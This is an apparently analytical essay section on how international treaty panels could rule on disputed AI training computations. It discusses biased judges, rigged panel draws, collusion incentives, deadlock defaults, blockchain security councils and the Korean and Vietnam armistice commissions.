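A slow processor can run the one-step check, and many more countries can make one than can make an AI accelerator. A panel that recomputes a single operator could therefore draw on a larger number of separate supply chains than the AI industry it judges. The parties should count the suppliers at each level before they count seats, and avoid giving any one supplier a majority of the seats.

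### Judges and arbitrators who favour their own side

Panel members with excellent equipment can still vote together because their governments want the same result. The closest evidence comes from international courts. The International Court of Justice has 15 judges, and each state in a case can appoint an additional judge if none of the 15 is its national.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo analysed how judges voted in disputes between states since the court began work in 1946. Judges voted for their own state about 90 per cent of the time. They also tended to favour states about as wealthy as their own and, less clearly, states with a similar political system. There was little or no evidence that military alliances influenced them, so keeping a party's formal allies off a panel might not remove much of the bias.

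Judges who vote this way may be sincere. A state that appoints a judge for a case will naturally pick someone whose legal views suit its argument, and lawyers trained in the same tradition may honestly read a treaty the same way. Loyalty and agreement can't be told apart by votes alone. Judges also rarely hear cases involving their own state, so there are few votes to study. But the judge's sincerity makes little difference to the opposing state if the vote against it is predictable.

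Arbitration between foreign investors and governments shows a similar pattern. Each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. In *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration* (2011), Albert Jan van den Berg, himself an arbitrator, reviewed about 150 decisions and found 34 dissents, nearly all by the arbitrator the losing party had appointed.

Arbitrators in these tribunals are often loyal to the side that appointed them, but van den Berg's finding makes that loyalty look more automatic than it is. He counted parties that had lost "in whole or in part", which describes both sides when a claim succeeds only partly. The losing side's arbitrator is also the one most likely to dissent for honest reasons, having been chosen for sympathetic views. And in more than three quarters of the decisions nobody dissented, so most arbitrators accepted results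 that went at least partly against the side that had appointed them.

Even one loyal member can have a large effect on a small panel. On a 3-of-5 panel without litigants, whose members each err 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong ruling rises from 0.86 to 5.2 per cent if one member always votes for the cheat, and to 27 per cent if two do. If the cheat and the honest party each have one loyal member, the two votes cancel out, as the litigants' own votes would.

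### How far a calculation restrains loyalty

A judge who favours one state can usually find a respectable legal argument for ruling its way. A panel member's biased vote on operator 2,731 is harder to defend, because under exact matching the rival governments on the panel can recognise a false vote as a lie.

This should reduce loyal voting, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The court and arbitration figures come from questions on which competent people can disagree, so they probably overstate how often a member would lie about arithmetic. They may be a better guide to the rest of the referee's work, where members still have to decide whether a message arrived on time, whether a machine failed by accident, and whether the claimant's record of its software was complete. A state that wants to help a friend without telling a provable lie will try to do so through these decisions.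 It can also avoid voting by reporting a broken machine.

Members have more room to favor a friend when results only need to match within a tolerance. A member can choose a machine or a software setting that puts its friend's output within the limit. This is another reason to insist on exact matching, and to fix deadlines and accepted excuses in the treaty before anyone knows whom those rules will help.

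### Drawing seats by lot

Drawing the members at random for each dispute makes them harder to bribe in advance and stops the parties from choosing their friends. But it works only if nobody can rig the draw.

Suppose the parties have to draw a panel of five from 15 eligible states. The treaty numbers all 3,003 possible panels. The parties can choose one with a coin flip, the method used by the gateway device described earlier. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals one. They then add the two numbers and divide the total by 3,003, and the remainder selects the panel.

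The party that reveals its number last can work out the panel before doing so. If it dislikes the panel, it can claim that its computer has failed and withhold its number. As calculated earlier, five corrupt states among the 15 have a 17 per cent chance of a majority on the panel. If a cheat can force one new draw, that chance rises to 31 per cent, and with three new draws it rises to 52 per cent. Replacing the missing number with zero doesn't prevent this, because the cheat can still choose between two panels.

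Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can guarantee a perfectly fair coin flip between two parties if either may quit, so changing the protocol can't fully solve this problem. The treaty could say that a party that withholds its number loses the dispute. That removes the incentive to withhold it, but would punish a state whose equipment really had failed. A gentler solution is to have each party split its number into Shamir shares and give them to several registries before either party reveals anything. If a party then goes silent, a quorum of registries can recover its number. A corrupt quorum could also recover it early, so this works only if most of the registries are honest. Alternatively, two diplomats could bring the numbers in sealed envelopes and open them together at the same table.

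Even a perfect draw protects only against bribes paid in advance, not against sympathies the 15 governments held before the dispute began. The parties could reduce this problem by each striking three states from the list before the draw, as lawyers do with jurors. If the honest party strikes three of the five corrupt states, the remaining two can't form a majority on a panel of five. If it strikes two corrupt states and one honest one, while the cheating party strikes three honest states, the chance of a corrupt majority is still 12 per cent.

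### Hiding the claimed answer

The executor and the technical body described earlier both work without knowing the claimed output. Panel members can work the same way if the parties' output hashes are withheld until the members have committed to their own results. A member that wants to help the claimant must then conspire with the claimant to learn the false hash.

Such a conspiracy would take little effort, since a SHA-256 hash is 64 characters in hexadecimal and a diplomat could read it over the telephone in a minute. Secrecy is still useful against a government that would bend the rules for an ally but wouldn't conspire with it.

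Mixing in fake disputes with known answers would reveal broken machines and careless members. It wouldn't catch a member conspiring with the claimant, because the claimant would tell its accomplice which dispute was real.

### Checking old rulings again

Anyone who later obtains the inputs can show that a ruling on arithmetic was false. Cankaya makes a similar point about stored records of AI work: a cheat has to fool both today's software and whatever inspectors use in the future, and its forged results may one day be checked with a zero-knowledge proof. Recomputing one operator takes little work, so a treaty body could repeat every disputed step after one, five and ten years, on new machines and with new software. This would also uncover shared faults that involved no bad faith.

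Someone has to keep the inputs. The claimant would want to lose them after a false ruling in its favour, but the challenger has a copy and a strong motive to preserve it. If the challenger is a sealed cluster that deletes its data, neutral states could hold an encrypted copy and split the key among themselves. Secrecy also matters less with time, and a tensor from a ten-year-old model may be worth so little that the claimant can let the public check it.

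Later checks deter only governments that care about being exposed later. Cankaya relies on Aumann and Lindell's idea, from cryptography, of a "covert adversary", a party that would cheat but can be deterred by the risk of exposure. This describes many states well. But a leader who expects to be out of office in five years may not worry about a check ten years away. A correction may also come too late to undo sanctions or a model's release.

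### Paying members to betray a conspiracy

In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), Dong, Wang and colleagues tried to make conspirators distrust one another. A client gives the same job to two cloud companies and compares their answers, which works unless the companies agree on a false answer. Both companies therefore pay a deposit. If their answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the job, and an honest company receives part of the deposit the cheat forfeits.

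The companies could respond with a private contract that fines whichever of them breaks their agreement. Dong and colleagues therefore have the client offer a reward to the first company that reports the conspiracy. That company can secretly give the client the correct answer while appearing to go along with the false one, so it avoids the private fine. Each company knows the other could do this, so conspiring becomes too risky. Dong and colleagues implemented the contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

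Such a reward would make it more expensive to corrupt a panel. If a member can collect 10 million dollars for reporting a plot, a cheat has to offer each accomplice more than that. Buying a false ruling from three of five members would then cost at least 30 million, although the treaty body would never pay more than one reward. The money should come from the conspirators' own deposits. Otherwise a claimant and a member could stage a conspiracy and share the proceeds.

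The scheme has two weaknesses in a treaty. First, it needs a trusted third party to establish which answer is correct, and the states set up a panel because they had no such party. A public zero-knowledge proof or a later recheck might replace the third party. Second, Dong and colleagues assume that the participants are companies trying to maximize profit. A government that votes for its ally expects decades of help in return, and no plausible deposit would outweigh that.

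Individual officials may be easier to persuade. A false vote requires technicians who know what the machine computed, and a reward or asylum might matter more to them than to their minister. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes among the simplest and most readily available ways to verify an AI agreement, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Falsifying a one-step check takes very few accomplices, since a small ministry team could run operator 2,731 and replace the result without anyone outside the room knowing.

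## What happens when the panel cannot rule

A panel member who is afraid to sign a false hash can still help an ally by signing nothing. Machines also break down, and honest members can disagree about whether a message arrived on time. A treaty therefore has to specify what happens if no verdict reaches the quorum. Whatever the default is, one of the parties may prefer it to an honest ruling.

### Who gains from a missing ruling

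Suppose a panel of five needs four votes and has 30 days to rule. If the claim stands when time runs out, a dishonest claimant needs to win over only two members, who then withhold their votes, while a dishonest challenger needs four. If the claim fails when time runs out, the challenger needs two and the claimant needs four. Under a simple majority, the three members needed to block a ruling could also issue one, so the default matters mainly when a member cannot vote.

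A party can also exploit the deadline without the panel's help. If the claim stands when the panel fails to rule within 30 days, the claimant can send the tensors on day 29 and leave the panel one day to check them. Giving the panel and each party separate clocks, as in chess, would prevent this. The panel's 30 days would run only while it had everything it needed, and a party that used up its own time would lose.

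If the claim fails by default, the challenger gains from delay. A model that its owner can't use loses value every month as newer models overtake it. If a challenger could start a new dispute as soon as the last one lapsed, twelve disputes would keep a rival's model locked for almost a year.

The treaty also needs a rule for whether the claimant can use the model during the 30 days. If the model stays locked, even a challenger that expects to lose can delay the claimant by a month. If the claimant is free to use the model, it might publish the weights, and no later ruling could undo that. One compromise is to allow only actions that the claimant can later reverse. For example, the claimant could continue training the model in a monitored data centre, but not publish or export it.

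The same compromise could apply after the deadline. The claimant would escape sanctions but wouldn't get permission to release the model. Both parties would then lose something from a deadlock, though not equally. A government that wanted the model only for its own use might be content to leave the dispute unresolved forever.

### Breaking a tie

A president could break tied votes. Suppose one member of a 3-of-5 panel is unavailable and the other four each err 10 per cent of the time. They tie in 4.9 per cent of cases. If the president's vote then decides, the chance of a wrong ruling rises from 0.37 to 2.8 per cent, the same as for a panel of three. A president known in advance would be the obvious person to bribe, so the panel should choose one by lot after the tie.

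A fresh panel helps if the first one deadlocked by accident. With a quorum of four and the same error rate, a panel of five fails to rule in 8.1 per cent of cases, and two panels in a row fail in only 0.66 per cent. A second panel is less useful against deliberate blocking. If 5 of 15 eligible states are corrupt, there is a 55 per cent chance that a panel of five drawn at random has enough of them to block a ruling but not to issue one. If the second panel is drawn from the other ten states, the chance that this is true of both panels is 23 per cent. The second panel also gives five more governments access to the tensors. If each seat has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, the chance of a leak rises from 9.6 to 18.3 per cent.

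Wider disclosure works better when the disagreement is about arithmetic. Once the parties have narrowed the dispute to one multiplication and addition, the claimant could publish the three numbers, and anyone who knows the rounding rules could do the calculation. Each dispute would reveal at most one parameter, so copying an eight-billion-parameter model this way would take eight billion disputes. A claimant that considers the input sensitive could show it to a few outsiders first.

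Disclosure doesn't help if the members disagree about whether a message was late or whether the claimant described its software completely. They then need an investigation to gather more evidence.

### Investigating a mismatch

Cankaya wants an investigation whenever the clusters in the auditing room disagree, but leaves its procedure open as a partly political question. Cankaya does require the parties to agree beforehand on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation, in a procedure that "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice".

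Baker and colleagues list steps that could fill part of this gap. They have in mind a state whose compliance is unclear, but most of the steps could also apply to a panel:

1. The inspectors ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. Each panel member could start by disclosing its software version and the hash it computed.
2. They investigate the suspicious area more intensively. The panel members could repeat the operation on spare machines and find the first calculation on which their results differ.
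3. They use more intrusive methods. A test may reveal more than a pass or a fail, and people may inspect material that only programs saw before, starting with the inspected state's own employees.
4. In extreme cases, they demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computers while they investigate.
5. If the case stays unclear, the enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability.

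The last step is meant to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. If each unresolved case carried a tenth of the full penalty, ten of them would add up to the penalty for one proven violation. But honest states would be penalized too. If 8.1 per cent of disputes deadlocked by accident, an honest claimant would incur an average of 0.8 per cent of the full penalty per dispute.

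An investigation also has to begin without another vote, because the members that blocked the ruling could block the investigation as well. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) draws a similar conclusion from a database of 33 arms-control treaties. States have historically avoided demanding special inspections of violators backed by a great power, so the paper proposes that anomalies in computer use automatically trigger inspections of AI facilities. A missing ruling on day 31 would be an even simpler trigger, since nobody would have to judge whether it is suspicious.

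### Rules that expire

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which also proposes paired processors, discusses a similar deadlock. Its proposed devices would enforce international rules on AI chips, and the rules would need regular updates as the technology changed. If the states couldn't agree on the next update, every chip might stop working.

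In the basic scheme, every member of a small group of "approvers" has to sign each update. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and smaller states could share a place as one bloc. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, measured by a clock on the device. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

The expiry date forces everyone to install the latest rules. Without it, a state could delay the update until its rivals had installed theirs, and then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid. But the expiry date also lets an approver refuse to sign as the deadline approaches and demand concessions from the others. This would be particularly dangerous if the approver had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable everyone's chips but its own.

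The majority extension weakens that threat but doesn't remove it. With three approvers, two can still refuse the extension and make demands of the third. Letting a single approver extend the rules would solve this, but a state could then sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips attest which version they are running, though a state could claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. They also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and refuses to sign conflicting updates.

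A simpler system would let a supermajority pass updates. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto instead, because the others could outvote them. A coalition might slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or press the leading AI power to share its technology. But they add that states might accept a supermajority rule if they were unsure who would be outvoted, since the rule would also restrain any single state that became too powerful.

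Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the vetoes. Advanced AI could affect everyone, so one can argue that its development should stop unless all the major powers consent. A veto would be easier to accept if it stopped only research chips and the chips that run finished models kept working. An expired device could also fall back on restrictive baseline rules that always allow small computations. They compare these rules to a bill of rights, but think the fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. Major states would probably also refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

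### From making rules to judging facts

The case for a veto is much weaker when the panel judges arithmetic. No calculation can show which chip rules are right, so a state that vetoes a rule may be defending a legitimate interest. But the output of operator 2,731 doesn't depend on anyone's interests, so a veto over the panel's finding about it mainly protects the party that got it wrong.

The hold-up problem, by contrast, carries over completely, because under unanimity a panel member could demand a trade deal in return for its vote. This is worse than bargaining over rules, where a compromise can leave everyone better off, because a partly correct ruling is no use to anyone.

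A treaty can set expiry dates for permissions but not for facts. For example, it could let a state run a model for three months at a time while a dispute was open, with a majority vote needed for each extension. This would put regular pressure on both parties without implying that the disputed output had changed.

The majority extension works because the states have already accepted the old rules. The nearest equivalent in a dispute is the last checkpoint that both parties accept. If the parties dispute step 6,348 of a 10,000-step run, the claimant could retrain from step 6,347 under supervision. It would repeat 3,653 steps, or about 37 per cent of the run. If the original training took three months, this would take roughly 33 days.

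This fallback gives both parties a result they can accept without a ruling on who was wrong. But it punishes an honest claimant, and a dishonest challenger would choose to dispute an early step. The claimant should therefore be able to recover the cost from the challenger if a later check shows that the original step was correct.

### Security councils on blockchains

The most extensive recent experience with fallback panels comes from rollups, which process transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and record the results on it. Many rollups use a dispute game, the form of refereed delegation in which a program is the referee and results stand unless someone challenges them.

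That program can have bugs, so many rollups also have a security council, a group whose members can jointly change the program or take other emergency measures. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), by a research group that monitors rollups, describes how several of them work:

| Rollup | Votes for emergency upgrade | Members who can block it | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 4 | None |
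| Optimism | 10 of 13 | 4 | The Optimism Foundation must also agree, but the council can pause the system alone |
| Celo | 6 of 8 | 3 | The company cLabs must also agree |
| Taiko | 7 of 9 | 3 | None; ordinary upgrades need 5 votes and token holders can veto them |

All four require at least 75 per cent of the members. According to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*, the second of three levels in L2BEAT's safety classification requires at least this threshold, and at least 26 per cent of members must come from outside the rollup's core team. Insiders then hold at most 74 per cent of the seats and can't reach the quorum alone. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin warns in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) that this is still far from perfect, because council members can collude, or someone can coerce or hack them all in the same way.

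A high quorum also lets a small minority decide the outcome if inaction favours an attacker. In August 2024, bugs in Optimism's dispute system forced it to fall back on results from a trusted proposer. L2BEAT had earlier considered such a fallback acceptable, since 10 of the 13 council members could reverse a false result. But its *Stages update* described how the Optimism Foundation could abuse the arrangement by switching to the version of the dispute system in which only it may propose and challenge results, then bribing four council members. The other nine would be one vote short of reversing a false result.

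Bankless explains that with a working proof system, an attacker can no longer succeed by bribing a few council members to do nothing, because the attack needs members to actively approve a change. For a treaty panel, this is an argument against letting disputed claims stand by default, at least when the quorum is high. But if disputed claims fail by default, a minority could block an honest claimant.

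Failure to vote is also hard to punish. L2BEAT notes that a vote by an Arbitrum council member is attributable but a missing vote isn't, because the member may have opposed the proposal or been unavailable. A treaty could require panel members who don't vote to sign a statement explaining why, so that a false excuse would at least be on record.

### Acting quickly without ruling

Councils are slow when their members check proposals carefully. L2BEAT found that Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours on average to act. L2BEAT therefore recommends separating the power to pause a system from the power to change it. The Optimism Foundation can pause Optimism without waiting for ten council signatures. The pause expires after six months, the Foundation can renew it only with the council's explicit approval, and the council can end it early. Scroll, another rollup, let 3 of its 12 council members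 order a pause but required 9 for an upgrade.

Low quorums can also keep a system running. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes a rollup where any 3 of 12 council members can process transactions if the normal operator stops, so ten members would have to refuse before the system failed. But L2BEAT doubts that the members could get the necessary equipment working in time.

A treaty panel could copy the distinction between temporary and permanent decisions. Two of five members might be enough to suspend the release of a disputed model for two weeks, while a finding of breach would take four. The same two members shouldn't be able to renew the suspension, or they could make it permanent.

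Such a temporary measure proved useful in April 2026, when Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether that a thief had taken from the Kelp DAO project. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) put the whole theft at $292 million. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly replaced part of the network's software with a version that could act in the thief's name, moved the money to a frozen address, and then restored the original software. Releasing the money required a separate decision by Arbitrum's token holders.

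Most users who replied to the announcement supported the freeze, but several pointed out that no published criteria defined when the council could impose one. One noted that the council had in effect shown it could impersonate any user. Rival states would hardly accept a panel with such open-ended powers, so they would need to list the permitted emergency measures beforehand.

They would also have to protect the panel from being dissolved. Scroll's council no longer exists because the team behind the rollup removed it. L2BEAT argues that token holders should have voted on such a change and had at least 30 days' notice. In a treaty, a party that expects to lose shouldn't be able to abolish the panel before it rules.

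### Three checks that fail differently

A rollup can add different kinds of proof instead of more people. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin proposes a system with three checks: a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation from a trusted execution environment, and a dispute game. Two of the three must support a result.

If the proof and the attestation agree, the result is final immediately. If only one supports the result, it becomes final after seven days, provided the dispute game clearly supports it too. A security council may update the trusted execution environment's program immediately, but must wait 30 days to change either of the other checks.

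Buterin derives this arrangement from three conditions. Suppose each check, and the council, has some number of votes, and two votes make a result final:

- The zero-knowledge proof and the attestation must have at least two votes between them, because the other options are too slow for a quick decision.
- The attestation and the council must have fewer than two between them, because they depend on trust and shouldn't be able to settle a result alone.
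- Zero-knowledge proofs must have fewer than two, because they still have too many bugs.

The proof can therefore have only one vote, so the attestation needs at least one. The attestation can't have more than one, and that leaves none for the council. The dispute game gets the third vote. Buterin prefers a dispute game to a second zero-knowledge proof because it works so differently from the first proof that one attacker is unlikely to find a bug in both.

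A treaty could replace the dispute game with recomputation by a panel, which would act only if the proof and the attestation didn't settle the case. Suppose the proof and the attestation each fail to give an answer in 5 per cent of disputes, independently of each other. If a failure of either sends the case to the panel, the panel would sit in about 10 per cent of disputes. If it deadlocked in 8.1 per cent of those, only 0.8 per cent of all disputes would end without a ruling. The members would also see the tensors far less often. These figures leave out deliberate attacks, and suitable zero-knowledge proofs for exact floating-point arithmetic don't exist yet.

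Having several checks can also reveal that one is broken. According to L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, the rollup Polygon zkEVM enters an "Emergency Mode" if someone produces two different valid proofs for the same transactions. Similarly, if one maker's chips attested to two different outputs for operator 2,731, the panel should stop relying on those chips, though the contradiction wouldn't show which party was right.

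### Commissions with balanced membership

Governments have often given the job of judging violations to a group whose members balance each other. After the wars in Korea and Vietnam, they tried three different voting rules:

| Commission | Members | Voting rule | If the members disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1953 | Sweden and Switzerland; Poland and Czechoslovakia | Equal numbers from each pair had to be present | The armistice had no tie-break |
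| Vietnam, 1954 | Canada, India and Poland | Majority, but unanimity for the gravest violations | On grave violations, they submitted majority and minority reports |
| Vietnam, 1973 | Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland | Unanimity | They forwarded their separate views, which didn't count as reports |

The Korean armistice ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953) set up a supervisory commission of four neutral nations. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's troops hadn't fought in Korea. The commission could act only with equal numbers from each pair present, so either pair could stop it by staying away.

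The neutral commission didn't rule on violations but reported to a military commission, which was supposed to settle them by negotiation. The military commission had five officers from each side and no chairman, so a finding needed the cooperation of the side it accused. It also had to wait for the neutral commission's evaluation before taking final action on an inspection team's report, so the neutral members could delay a case. If the inspectors disagreed, any of them could write a separate report, but it counted as "informational only".

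For Vietnam in 1954, the negotiators chose a three-member panel chaired by India. The agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1954), let the panel adopt most recommendations by majority and gave the chair the deciding vote if the votes were divided. Findings on violations that might restart the war, such as refusing to withdraw troops or entering the other side's zone, had to be unanimous, so a single member could block the most serious findings.

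Even when a finding was blocked, the commission had to send its majority and minority reports to the members of the Geneva Conference, which had negotiated the agreement. In 1962, India and Canada reported that both North and South Vietnam had broken the agreement, and Poland dissented, so the governments that received the report knew each member's position. The war continued anyway, since the commission could not enforce its conclusions.

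The 1973 negotiators gave up majority voting altogether. The Paris agreement (CVCE, *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam*, 2001) required all four members of the international commission to approve every report. It also sent that commission any disagreements from a military commission of the warring parties. Because both bodies decided by unanimity, a deadlock in the military commission could repeat itself in the international one. A treaty would have the same flaw if it referred a split panel's case to a council with the same vetoes.

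Two other provisions from 1973 are worth copying. If the parties couldn't agree on a new budget, the old one continued, so no party could shut the commission down by refusing to approve its funding. A member that wanted to leave had to give three months' notice, and the parties then had to consult on a replacement. Canada left that summer and Iran took its place.

The 1954 approach to disagreement suits a computing panel better than the 1973 approach. If five members can't reach a quorum, they can still publish five signed statements with their reasons. Readers of a split report about troop movements have to decide whom they believe, but if the panel splits over operator 2,731, someone with access to the inputs can repeat the calculation and identify which members made a mistake.

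### When inspectors can't get in

A different voting rule wouldn't have saved the Korean commission's inspections, because even if all four members had agreed, they couldn't have reported on weapons they weren't allowed to see. The armistice provided for ten teams at ports and ten mobile teams in reserve. According to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, the mobile teams soon disbanded, and by 1956 the commission had given up monitoring arms. It became a largely diplomatic body. According to internal reports, North Korea obstructed the commission by giving it false information and too little assistance.

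The commission survived for decades after that. Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007) reported that Swedish, Swiss and Polish delegates were still meeting, although North Korea had not recognized the armistice since 1991. When Czechoslovakia split, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor, so that seat disappeared. A panel whose balance depends on particular states needs a rule for replacing them that neither side can veto.

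Without joint inspections, each side supplies its own facts. In an early United Nations debate, a delegate said that most of the information about alleged violations came from South Korea or the United Nations Command. When North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island in 2010, a nine-nation team investigated and the neutral commission only observed. The team's findings, published by the United Nations (2010), relied largely on South Korean and American military sources. The findings may well have been correct, but this reliance gave North Korea an easy excuse to reject them.

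The treaty should therefore treat a split vote and a refusal of access as different events. A tie-break can resolve a split vote. For a refusal of access, Baker and colleagues suggest making failure to cooperate a violation in itself, whatever the state may be hiding. The panel could then rule that a state hadn't delivered its data without deciding whether its training result was false. The 1954 Vietnam agreement likewise required the commission to tell the conference members whenever someone hindered its work.

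Refusing access is harder in a dispute over one operator than it was in a Korean port. Both parties hold the input tensors and have accepted their hashes, so the challenger can deliver the tensors if the claimant refuses. The panel would detect altered data at once by checking the hashes. A host government could still lock the room where the panel's machines are, but the panel could move such a small calculation to another country if the treaty allowed it.

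This holds only once a challenger has repeated the training. A state that wants to avoid a ruling would do better to withhold the data, code or starting weights that the challenger needs to repeat it. No dispute would then reach the panel, so it couldn't deadlock. The duty to cooperate and its deadlines must therefore begin when another state asks to repeat part of the run.
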